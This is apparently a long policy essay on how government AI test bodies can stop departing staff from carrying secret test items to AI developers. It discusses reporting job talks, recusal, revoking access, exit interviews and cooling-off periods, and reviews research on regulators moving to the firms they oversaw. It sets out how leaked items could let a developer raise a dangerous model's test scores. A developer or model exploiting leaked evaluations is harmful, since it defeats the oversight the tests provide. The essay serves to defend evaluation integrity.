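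Developers may have their own reasons to accept such terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. To protect the developer's secrets, it suggests vetting, limits on what evaluators can take offsite, and contractual cooling-off periods. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators of this kind. A test body that accepts these restrictions on its own staff is in a good position to ask for restrictions on its former staff in return.

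A ban on roles would not stop a former tester from talking to colleagues, as Sweet did over lunch at KPMG.

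## Job offers, departures and cooling-off periods

A test body can limit what a departing tester could tell her new colleagues by finding out early that she is talking to a developer about a job and making sure she sees nothing new from then on. This can often do more than the best-known control, a *cooling-off period*, during which a person who has left may not take certain jobs or do certain work. A cooling-off period begins only after she has learned everything she is going to learn.

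### Reporting job talks

Holder and Wada leaked secrets while they were still at the PCAOB and hoping for jobs at KPMG, so a rule that took effect only when someone resigned would have come too late to prevent those leaks.

American federal ethics rules take effect much sooner. An employee counts as seeking work once she sends a company her CV or responds to its approach with anything other than a refusal. Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. A test body could apply both rules to everyone who has seen current test items, regardless of grade, because a junior engineer who writes items may know far more of the item bank than the director.

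People will hide their job talks if they lose too much by reporting them. Suppose a tester reports one exploratory phone call, loses all her access that afternoon, and then hears nothing more from the developer. Her colleagues will notice, and the next person to get such a call will probably keep quiet about it. The test body can avoid this by responding in stages.

| Stage | What the tester does | What the test body does |
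|---|---|---|
| She sends a CV or replies with interest | Reports it within three working days | Takes her off that developer's tests and shows her no new items |
| The developer invites her to a final interview or makes an offer | Reports it the same day | Suspends her access to current items, scorers and transcripts |
| She accepts | Gives her start date and new role | Ends all remaining access that day and holds the exit interview |
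| The talks fail | Reports that they are over | Restores her access |

The test body shouldn't rely only on a tester's own reports, since self-declaration failed at Pearson and in South Korea. Its testing agreements could require a developer to ask any government tester it interviews to confirm in writing that she has told her employer, and to make no offer until she does. She would still decide when to tell her employer, and the developer could not claim later that it didn't know where she worked.

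### Stepping back from the developer's tests

*Recusal* means withdrawing from work on a matter in which one has a personal interest. American federal employees must recuse themselves from matters that would affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job, and failing to do so is a crime under 18 U.S.C. § 208. The law is meant to prevent favours. For example, a scorer who hopes to join a developer might, without quite meaning to, decide that an ambiguous transcript shows the developer's model asking permission.

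The test body should therefore have someone else recheck the judgements she made about that developer's models after the talks began. Similarly, if an analyst leaves an American credit-rating agency to work for a company she helped to rate in the past year, the agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating.

Recusal is much weaker at protecting secrets, and weaker for an AI test body than for the PCAOB. An inspector who actually withdraws from work on KPMG stops learning which KPMG audits the PCAOB will inspect. An AI test body uses the same bank of test items for every developer, so a tester who moves from OpenAI's tests to Google's still reads items that may be used to test OpenAI's next model. Her recusal has to cover those shared items as well as the company.

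Recusal may also fail to satisfy outsiders, as happened to Matt Clifford. He was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with British public money, when he joined Anthropic in 2026 as managing director of international affairs. He meant to keep both jobs, but The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he gave up the ARIA post.

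ARIA was an Anthropic customer, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers. A government department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that he would step back from any ARIA business that could create a conflict of interest. According to Anthropic, ARIA's executives and outside lawyers handled the commercial talks behind an ethical wall, an arrangement that stops information passing between people in the same organisation.

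Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the overlap between Clifford's roles at Anthropic and ARIA a clear conflict of interest. Five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while he presented the decision as his own. At the minister's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards much like those that had just proved unacceptable. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but asked to see the conflict assessments.

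Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper, and the case doesn't show that information got through the wall. But only ARIA and Anthropic gave assurances that the wall held, and outsiders couldn't check. A test body that lets a former employee stay on as an adviser could face the same doubts. Irving's case is easier because his planned nonprofit is not a developer. If an adviser did join a developer, the test body should treat them as a leaver, show them no current items, and publish the terms of the arrangement.

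### Cutting off access

A test body can take weeks to cut off a departing employee's access if nobody has planned for it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, had this problem in 2019. On 1 August its executive director, Adam Farkas, told the EBA that he intended to become chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for large banks. He could still see confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks later.

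In 2020 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that this was maladministration. She recommended that the EBA cut off a person's access as soon as it learned of such a move, and the EBA agreed.

Seven weeks is easily long enough to run and score a whole test. If a tester who was leaving to join a developer read every transcript from a 100-item form during that time, she could leave knowing up to 100 more items from a 1,000-item bank than she did when she announced her plans.

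The test body has to cut off a departing staff member's access to more than the item files. She may also have access to transcripts, scoring code, shared notebooks, chat channels and the calendar invitation for the meeting to set the next pass limit. Charnock and colleagues recommend activity logs and rapid procedures for revoking access, to protect a developer's secrets from evaluators who work in its offices. A test body can apply the same measures to its own staff.

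Someone should also use the logs to check which items a leaver opened or copied in the three months before she reported the talks, and whether she needed them for her work. Sweet copied the PCAOB's files shortly before he left, while he was still allowed to open them. An unusual pattern may have an innocent explanation, but the test body can easily ask the leaver about it only while she still works there.

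Her manager should also tell the team, on the same day, that she may no longer discuss current items. Otherwise a colleague who doesn't know might ask for her opinion on a new item over lunch. The announcement also makes the rule clear to her friends on the team, which matters because both finance leaks continued through former colleagues.

A small test body will find all this hard. If a departing employee is the only person who understands a particular scorer, removing her access may stop a test halfway through. The body can avoid this by making sure in advance that two people know each scorer, although two people could then leave with the knowledge. She can spend her notice period on work that involves no secrets, such as improving published software, writing up retired test items for study, or teaching new staff general methods.

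### The exit interview

The test body should hold a departing employee's exit interview on the day it cuts off her access, which may be weeks before her last day at work. She will still remember recent meetings clearly, and the test body will have time to fill gaps in the record before she leaves.

The interviewer goes through the exposure record with her, using item numbers and short neutral labels such as "office assistant, file storage", so that the interview doesn't refresh her memory of the items.

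The most valuable questions are about things that no computer logged, such as whether a colleague described an item to her, whether she saw transcripts on somebody else's screen, or whether she heard what the new pass limit would be. If she knows 150 items according to the record, and she recalls spending an afternoon helping a colleague fix 20 others that she never opened herself, her total rises to 170.

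The interviewer should also ask which team she is joining, who will manage her, and whether anyone at the developer has already asked her about government tests. The last question makes it easy for an honest person to report something that made her uncomfortable. Her contract should require her to tell the test body about later job changes while items she knows are still in use, because otherwise the running total for each developer will soon be wrong.

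She should leave with a written list of what she *may* talk about, such as published tools, retired items and ordinary professional skills. If the test body tells her only that everything is secret, she will have to guess which parts of that it really means, and she may guess wrong.

By the end of the interview, the test body should have a list of the items to replace first and an updated total for the developer that is hiring her.

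### What existing rules ban

The rules below cover people who move from checking organisations to working for them. They differ greatly in what they forbid.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it bans | How long | Pay while waiting | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k) | Senior examiners who led oversight of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months | Any paid work for that bank or the company that controls it, including consulting | One year | No | Banking agencies, with fines and industry bans of up to five years |
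| US auditors joining clients, 15 U.S.C. § 78j-1(l) | People who worked on a listed company's audit | The old firm may not audit the company if they become its chief executive or a top finance officer | One year | Not needed, since they may take the job | SEC, mainly against the audit firm |
| US aviation inspectors, 49 U.S.C. § 44711(d) | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors and their supervisors | Representing an airline they inspected in its dealings with the FAA | Two years | Not needed | FAA, against the airline |
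| General US rule, 18 U.S.C. § 207 | Former federal executive-branch employees | Representing others to the government on matters they handled; for senior staff, most lobbying of their old agency | Permanent for matters they worked on personally, one or two years for other limits | Not needed | Justice Department, including by prosecution |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Senior civil servants, and junior ones with relevant dealings | Whatever wait or conditions the government sets | Up to two years | No general right | Mostly their own department, with no criminal penalty |
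| EU Staff Regulations, Article 16 | Former officials, and other EU staff by extension | Work related to their last three years' duties, if the institution forbids it; for senior staff, lobbying former colleagues | Two years, or one for lobbying | Not normally | Their old institution, through discipline |

Only the rule for bank examiners automatically bans taking the job. The British and EU rules let the employer decide case by case, and the other three allow a person to start work the next day.

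The general American rule, which is the one most likely to apply to somebody leaving CAISSI, does very little to protect test items. Suppose an engineer there helps to evaluate a developer's model and then joins that developer. She is probably permanently barred from representing the developer to the government in a dispute about that evaluation. However, she may write training tasks for the developer, and even advise the colleagues who represent it in the dispute. The law is meant to stop former insiders from using their influence on the government, and she can use what she knows without contacting anyone there.

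Stricter American rules have become less likely. Headley (2026), in *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets "revolving door" restrictions lapse*, reported that Donald Trump promised in 2023 to ban federal workers from taking jobs at companies they regulate, but as president had not done so by February 2026. He had also revoked President Biden's ethics pledge for appointees without replacing it. The pledge would have done little to keep tests secret, because most engineers who write test items are not political appointees.

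The aviation rule also deals with influence, but AI test bodies share the problem it addresses. The rule followed a 2008 scandal in which an FAA supervisor was found to have let Southwest Airlines fly planes that were overdue for inspection. The airline's manager for dealing with the FAA had once worked under that supervisor at the agency. A similar rule for AI would stop a former tester from representing her new employer in its dealings with the test body. It would be a small burden on her and would give former colleagues fewer occasions to tell her about new test items, though they could still meet socially.

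In Britain, an advisory committee known as ACOBA used to review the moves of former ministers and the most senior officials. Critics often complained that it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now handles cases involving the most senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles those of former ministers. Departments still handle everyone else. If an engineer left the AI Security Institute, officials in her own department would therefore normally decide her case, though they may know little about which test items she has seen.

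Of the three governments, the European Commission has the strongest powers over its testers. Staff who leave the AI Office must tell the Commission about any job they take up within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work during their last three years there and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. If the Commission doesn't respond within 30 working days, the job counts as approved.

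Farkas's case shows that an institution may be reluctant to use its power to forbid a move. The EBA let him join the lobby group on condition that, for a time, he did not lobby the EBA or work on some of the subjects he had dealt with there. The Ombudsman found that the EBA should have forbidden the move. She reasoned that if the power did not cover the head of a banking regulator going straight to a bank lobby, it was hard to imagine a move it would cover. The conditions were also hard to enforce, because the EBA could not listen in on his conversations with his new staff.

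### Why the bank examiners' rule doesn't transfer easily

The rule for bank examiners has two features that would suit AI tests badly if a test body copied it to get a firm ban.

A bank examiner who changes jobs has to avoid only the bank she examined. Her most sensitive knowledge is about that bank, so this narrow ban covers much of the problem. But an AI tester's knowledge of secret test questions is useful to every developer whose models will be tested on them. A ban would have to cover all those developers, which would shut her out of most of the best jobs in her field. The examiners' rule can also fail when an examiner joins another firm that assigns her to work on the bank she examined, as happened when Bansal joined Goldman Sachs and was put to work on Bank A.

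The rule also applies only to senior examiners, which makes sense if the worry is that a powerful official will go easy on a bank that might hire her. With a secret test, the wait should depend on how much of the test a person has seen. The test body could set it from the exposure record, so that a director who has read ten items could leave at once while an engineer who has read 300 would have to wait.

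### Waiting helps only if the test changes

If a test body never replaces its items, a cooling-off period protects only the tests that take place before it ends. A tester who waits two years and then joins a developer takes with her every item she still remembers, and all of those items are still in use.

Suppose the test body replaces a fixed share of its item bank every quarter, choosing the items at random. The share of her knowledge that is still live after a wait is:

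live share = (1 − share replaced each quarter)^(number of quarters)

| Replaced each quarter | Live after six months | Live after one year | Live after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 72% | 52% | 27% |
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 6% |

Doubling the rate of replacement does about as much as doubling the wait. At 15% a quarter, 27% of what she knows is still current after two years, while at 30%, 24% is still current after one year. If the test body wanted that share down to a tenth, she would have to wait about three and a half years at the slower rate and just over a year and a half at the faster one.

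The difference is clearest when several people join the same developer. The five leavers in the earlier example together knew 56% of the item bank, which brought the dangerous model's average score down to 20.5%. If all five waited a year and the test body replaced no items, the score would still be 20.5%. If the test body replaced 15% of the items each quarter, the leavers would know about 29% of the bank and the model would score about 30%. If it replaced 30% each quarter, they would know about 13% and the model would score about 35%.

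Random replacement is wasteful, however. The exposure record shows which items each leaver has seen, so the test body can replace those first. The necessary wait is then roughly:

wait in quarters = items the leaver knows / items replaced each quarter

A test body that replaces 150 of its 1,000 items each quarter could remove all the items known to a leaver who knows 150 within three months, by replacing those first. Otherwise, half of them would still be in use after a year. Replacing the items known to all five leavers, about 556 in total, would take a little over eleven months. A short cooling-off period can therefore provide most of the benefit of a long one, if the test body keeps good records and has writers ready.

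A short wait is also affordable. British employers often put departing staff on *garden leave*, which means they stay employed and paid but do no work. At the British institute's top ordinary salary of £145,000, three months would cost £36,250 plus pension contributions. That is much less than the £300,000 it would cost to replace 150 items at the invented price of £2,000 each. It is also easier to hold someone to her duties while she is still an employee than after she has left.

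The cooling-off period should run from the day the tester last saw a current test item. If she loses access at the start of a three-month notice period, she serves three months of the cooling-off period on full pay, instead of starting it only when she leaves.

These formulas count only test items, and they assume that each replacement is really new. If the writers just move the story about backups to a different office, training on the old version may still help a developer with the new one, as rewritten items helped in some of the puzzle experiments. Knowledge of the test methods also stays useful after the items are replaced. For people who design scorers and set limits, the test body should base the wait on when it next plans to change the scorers and limits, and three months will often be too short.

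### What the hiring developer should do

On Sweet's first day at KPMG, Middendorf asked him about an inspection, so a developer needs instructions before a former tester arrives. The test body should send a written warning to the developer's lawyers as soon as the tester accepts the job. The letter would state that she knows secret tests, name their broad subjects, and forbid anyone to ask her about them. It should not list test items or describe how the tests work, because that would leak secret information.

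The warning also has legal value. In English law, a company that receives information it knows is confidential generally has to respect that confidence, even if it never signed anything with the owner. A developer with the letter on file would find it hard to argue that its engineers thought she had invented her practice tasks.

The *assignment* should, like the ban on roles described earlier, keep her away from training and practice tests in the subjects where she knows current items. Developers can make the ban easier to verify by enforcing it in software. If her account cannot open the training data for cyber tasks, the company's permission records will show that, and nobody has to rely on her manager's memory. The ban should also cover informal help, because an engineer who is not allowed to edit a training task could still help her colleagues with it in their chat channel.

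In the *certification* proposed earlier, the developer would describe her work and confirm that it has delivered the warning, blocked the relevant access and briefed her managers. The developer would renew the certificate whenever she changes teams, until the test body reports retiring the last item she knew. Evaluators with the employee-like access that Charnock and colleagues describe could compare the certificate with the permission records.

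Developers already accept some related terms from private evaluators. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before their release, does not allow firms to train on any part of its evaluations. A government test body could adopt a similar clause that also covers test items someone has reconstructed from memory.

It is harder to decide what to do about a developer that refuses. The rule for auditors is clever because it makes the hiring company bear the consequences. If a company hires its auditor as finance chief too soon, it has to find another audit firm, which is a real burden because listed companies need an audit. A British or American test body that responded by refusing to test a developer's model might be doing the developer a favour. It would be better to run the test anyway, on items the former tester has never seen, and attach a statement that the developer declined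 to certify her role. CAISI could send that statement to other agencies, though at present it could not publish it. The EU's AI Office is in a much stronger position because it can insist on a test.

### What AI proposals recommend

People who design AI oversight have started to propose cooling-off periods, but mostly for reasons other than protecting tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends them, without specifying a length, for people moving in either direction between AI companies and the organisations that audit them. The aim is to keep auditors independent, so that nobody writes a lenient report about a future or former employer.

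They also recognise that a long wait could exclude too many experts from a small field. They suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could instead work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. Auditors would have to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

That compromise makes sense for independence, because a subcontractor has less influence over the conclusions, but it could work badly for secrecy. The narrow technical task might well be writing or checking test items, and a subcontractor who returns to a developer after six months would still know them. A test body using this arrangement should give the subcontractor items it plans to retire soon, or work that involves no items.

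The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers conflicts of interest. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer, and forbids payment that depends on the results. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, applies it through rules on funding, control by developers and disclosure. Neither account mentions a limit on where an evaluator may work next, so an evaluator could follow every rule they describe and still move straight to a job at a developer.

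Charnock and colleagues come closest to addressing secrecy, but they focus on the developer's secrets. They suggest making evaluators wait before joining one of the developer's competitors. They point out that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who can often go straight to a competitor. They also suggest making an evaluator wait before joining a developer she has assessed, so that she has less reason to soften her findings. They accept that this would make recruitment harder, and they consider a blanket ban on evaluators with earlier ties to developers impractical.

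A test body that sends evaluators into developers' offices could use one cooling-off agreement to meet both its own aims and the developers'. Each developer wants evaluators to wait before joining its competitors, and the test body wants them to wait before joining any developer. Developers therefore have their own reason to accept most of what the test body needs, though they are less likely to welcome a wait before they can hire the evaluators themselves.

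Legislators have paid less attention to evaluators' next jobs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare recent American laws and bills on outside checks of AI:

- Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to have an annual audit from 2028, by auditors who are competent and financially independent of them.
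- California's SB 813, enacted in September, lets organisations apply for official recognition as verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods.
- California's AB 1405, enacted the same month, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.
- The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department.

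The comparison lists no limit on later employment for any of the four, but it covers only their main provisions, so the full texts or later regulations could contain one. The requirements it lists would still allow an auditor to be financially independent of a developer on the day she signs her report and accept a job there a month later. The three enacted laws deal with private auditors and verifiers, so they would not restrict an engineer who left CAISSI for a developer.

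## Whether limits on later jobs work, and what they cost in recruitment

Any limit on later jobs will put some people off working for a test body, so it needs to achieve something in return. Researchers have done a fair amount of work on officials who leave for the firms they oversaw, most of it on American financial regulators. Nearly all of this work is about whether officials treat future employers gently, or what firms gain by hiring them. Hardly any of it measures whether officials took secrets with them, which is what a test body most needs to know.

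### Two accounts of the revolving door

One theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them, which researchers call *quid pro quo*, rent-seeking or regulatory capture. The rival theory, the *human capital* or *regulatory schooling* hypothesis, is that firms hire officials for their expertise, so officials work harder to gain and display it, and later bring good practice to the firms.

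A tester who hopes to join a developer might score an ambiguous transcript in its model's favor. But she might also write unusually clever test items to impress its engineers. These two possibilities lead to different predictions, and researchers can check most of them.

| | If officials go easy on future employers | If officials work to show their skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before they leave | Softer, above all towards the firm that later hires them | Tougher, or at least no softer |
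| When they leave | Less often while their agency is enforcing hard | More often then, because firms need their expertise |
| The firm after the hire | Gets lighter treatment | Complies better or takes fewer risks |
| Effect of limiting later jobs | Stricter enforcement | Less effort, because skill pays off less |

Each account could be true of some people, but neither deals with leaks. A tester could score every model strictly, write excellent test items, and then describe all of those items to her next employer.

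### Whether officials go easy on future employers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mainly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The result held after accounting for differences in how generous examiners were overall and in the quality of firms' applications.

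Examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to firms that might have hired them, measured as other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that those patents were of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

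Patent examiners, however, have unusual freedom. Even junior examiners decide cases largely alone, because busy supervisors approve most of their work with little checking. Examiners can also see the filing firm's name on the cover sheet. A test body can give its scorers much less freedom by having software score what it can and deleting the developer's name from transcripts before people score the rest, though some scorers may still recognise a model from its style.

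Among SEC lawyers, the evidence mostly points the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The paper measures each lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

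SEC lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from them. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28% higher for lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for this kind of work than for those who joined a typical firm. But lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency.

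This study looks at cases only after the SEC has filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did a firm a favour by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. At a body that tests AI, the equivalent favour would be leaving a hard subject out of a test, which nobody could detect from the scores.

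Bank regulators' careers also fit the schooling account. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared how often regulators left for private jobs with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs.

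This comparison covers regulators as a group, so it can't show whether a particular examiner did a particular bank a favour. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve". Banks in trouble with regulators may also hire more people simply because they understand the rules, whether or not those people had been strict.

The answer seems to depend on the job. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on the SEC alone as inconclusive. The patent study is more worrying for a test body because the examiners who left, like testers on a tour of duty, had usually stayed only a few years and went to jobs that paid much more.

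Like testers on a tour of duty, the examiners who left had usually stayed only a few years and went to jobs that paid much more.

### What firms gain from the people they hire

Financial firms that hire former regulators seem to become more cautious. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied executives' careers between 2001 and 2015. A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced that it had hired a former regulator. In the following quarter, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average level. Hiring people from agencies that didn't regulate the firm had no such effect.

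Shive and Forster also found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire, though they had data only on public enforcement. The hire may not have caused the firm's caution either. A firm that has already decided to take fewer risks, perhaps because its regulator told it to, might hire a former regulator to help it do so.

Of these studies, only *The revolving door between large audit firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera, 2022) tried to separate expertise from leaks. The researchers took up the question after prosecutors charged the KPMG defendants. They identified 104 former PCAOB inspection staff who had taken senior jobs at the 11 largest audit firms and compared the hires with the results of 2,361 inspections, according to *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, a summary from their university, UNC Kenan-Flagler.

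Audit firms hired more people from the PCAOB after doing badly in its inspections. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection, rather than 9, hired roughly two people from the PCAOB over the next 18 months instead of the usual one. Its inspection results then improved, but mostly in the year after the hire.

The researchers used this delay to distinguish the two explanations. A stolen inspection list should help at once and then go out of date, whereas a new hire needs time to retrain staff and change procedures. They concluded that expertise explained the pattern better. Audit firms' hires from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules but doesn't inspect audits, didn't improve inspection results, so the benefit came from something specific to the PCAOB.

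But this test would have missed the known leak at KPMG. Sweet joined the firm in 2015, and its results improved in 2016, after Wada had supplied newer names. A year's delay between a hire and better results is therefore weak evidence that nobody leaked anything.

The number of deficiencies is also a doubtful measure of audit quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that a recent drop in the largest firms' deficiencies was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, but says the cause could be better auditing, a change in how the PCAOB inspects, or a softer attitude.

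Even if Hendricks and colleagues are right about expertise, their result is bad news for a body that tests AI. An audit firm that learns how inspectors judge audits and improves all its audits to match has done what the PCAOB wants. In AI testing, the same understanding is method knowledge, which a developer can use to get better test results without making its model safer.

A little evidence suggests that officials' inside knowledge is worth most soon after they leave government. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies. Companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left the agency within the previous two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the person's knowledge. This gives some support to making people wait before they take such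 jobs, but winning a contract is very different from passing a secret test, and the people who write test items rarely become top executives.

### Whether restrictions change behaviour

The best evidence on restrictions comes from the one-year limit on senior American officials lobbying their old agency, because it applies only above a certain salary threshold ($172,400 in basic pay in 2021). *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used records of 22 million federal employees to see whether people avoided crossing the threshold.

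In 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just less than the salary at which limits on later jobs begin. The researchers estimate that 49% of regulators in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 a year to avoid the limits. SEC staff were exempt until 2013 and began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the salary line became more active in enforcement than colleagues below it, who could still contact the agency after leaving. This supports the leniency account and conflicts with what deHaan and colleagues found at the same agency. More enforcement isn't always better, but the comparison is stronger than most because the change in the law affected only some of the lawyers.

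Kalmenovitz and colleagues then modelled the effects of different rules. They predict that extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and the supply of staff by 0.2%. These figures are uncertain, since Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarises an earlier draft, gives almost 3% for leniency and 0.07% for staff.

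A test body shouldn't assume that a ban on working for developers would have the same small effect on recruitment, because a ban would restrict staff's later careers far more than a limit on lobbying does.

People also adjust their behaviour to any threshold. Elisa Wirsching's 2025 paper *Sorting for K Street*, as described by PoliSciData, reports similar behaviour among congressional staff. If a test body based the length of a wait on the exposure record, its staff would have a reason to see fewer items. That would be useful if they stopped reading items they didn't need, but they might also read items on a colleague's screen to keep them out of the record, which would be harmful.

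Stricter limits can reduce the moves they target. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators with states that had not yet done so or never did. The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office from 6.1% to about 2.2%. However, this kind of rule is easy to check because lobbyists have to register, whereas there is no public register of who writes a developer's training tasks.

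The same laws discouraged people from running for office. An average of 0.14 fewer new candidates entered each race, a drop of about 15% from the usual 0.92, but sitting legislators became more likely to seek another term. A test body might also keep its staff longer if leaving became less attractive. Fewer people would then leave, but each would have seen more of the item bank.

There is less evidence on whether restrictions improve government decisions. Fisman and colleagues cite one study in which limits on the later jobs of officials who issue municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, probably because banks had less influence over the officials. They also cite an older study of utility regulators that found little effect on electricity prices. None of this research shows whether a restriction prevented a leak.

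### Recruiting testers under tighter limits

Test bodies are at a disadvantage in recruiting because developers pay so much more. For someone who works at a test body for two years and then joins a developer, the main cost of the job is two years without a developer's pay. A one-year ban on joining a developer, spent in another job at government-level pay, would extend that to three years, raising the cost by half. A six-month ban would raise it by a quarter.

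Test bodies also have few candidates to choose from. LawAI found that most American experts in AI security work outside government, and that people working at the frontier of the technology have the most current knowledge. Leading developers employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while the government's teams are small. If a strict rule put off ten good candidates, a test body might struggle to replace them.

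The decision is harder for people who come from developers, because they often hold shares or options. LawAI reports that federal conflict-of-interest rules may force them to sell, which is unappealing for a short appointment. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, told The New York Times that selling his Anthropic stake was "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026. That is about a 225-fold increase, though a stake would have grown less because new investment would have diluted it.

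Shares also make it costly for a tester to wait before joining a developer. If the developer offers her shares worth a fixed sum, and the price doubles while she waits a year, she will receive half as many as if she had joined at once, and no government salary would make up for the loss.

Staff who have worked for both government and AI developers are valuable because they know how developers train models and where models tend to fail. There is some evidence that they don't favour their old colleagues. In a sample of 195 cases, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. Keeping such people out of government just because they may return to industry would be a mistake.

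Strict limits may also change who applies. Fisman and colleagues found that lobbying restrictions discouraged moderate candidates more than ideologically extreme ones, who had less interest in becoming lobbyists later. A test body that closed off jobs at developers might likewise recruit mostly people who would never want one. They would be less likely to leak. But if the staff all distrusted developers, they might miss reasonable explanations for a bad result, and developers might find their conclusions easier to dismiss. The comparison is speculative because legislators differ from engineers in many ways.

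All this favours narrow limits over broad ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a summary of research on 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies, argues that restrictions should depend on the agency a person leaves and the role they take. The ban on training roles described earlier does this, and it lets a former tester accept a salary and shares from a developer immediately. It will still deter a specialist whose only attractive offer is to train models in the subject she tested.

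In the United States, a test body could also recruit more people whose next job is unlikely to be at a developer. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and some other outside organizations and share the cost of their pay. LawAI treats the Act's exclusion of for-profit companies as a drawback, but it is partly an advantage for keeping tests secret, since a borrowed professor normally returns to her university. She might still consult for a developer, so her agreement should cover consulting.

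### What paid leave would cost

A test body can reduce the burden of waiting by paying people while they wait. Suppose one has 100 technical staff, about as many as the British institute, and 20% leave each year, half of them for developers. Ten people would then need paid leave. At the institute's top ordinary salary of £145,000, six months' pay is £72,500 each, so the total is:

10 × £72,500 = £725,000 a year

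The total is about 1.1% of the British institute's £66 million budget. The turnover figures are invented, and using the top salary for everyone overstates the pay. But the total leaves out employer pension contributions, which would add about £108,000 at the rates in the institute's July advertisement.

Turnover matters more than either of these. If everyone stayed for exactly two years, 50 people would leave each year. If half of them joined developers, their paid leave would cost about £1.8 million, or 2.7% of the budget.

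The leave would also reduce staff capacity. If ten people each took six months, a body with a fixed number of posts would lose five working years, or 5% of its technical capacity. Staff may also find £72,500 too little compensation. Someone with an offer of £1 million a year would give up £500,000 by waiting six months and get back less than 15% of it. Developers could cover the rest with a signing bonus, and might prefer that to losing a good candidate.

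There seems to be no published figure for the cost of writing and checking a secret test item, so the cost of leave can't be properly compared with the cost of replacing items. At the invented price of £2,000 per item used earlier, the £725,000 spent on leave would pay for about 360 new items. If all ten people left at about the same time, and each knew 150 items drawn independently from a bank of 1,000, together they would know about 800. Replacing those would cost £1.6 million, a little over twice as much as the leave. If items cost £10,000 each, as simulated networks easily might, replacing them would cost £8 million, about 11 times as much as the leave.

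A test body that can afford only one of the two should buy the new items, since leave alone would just delay the problem.

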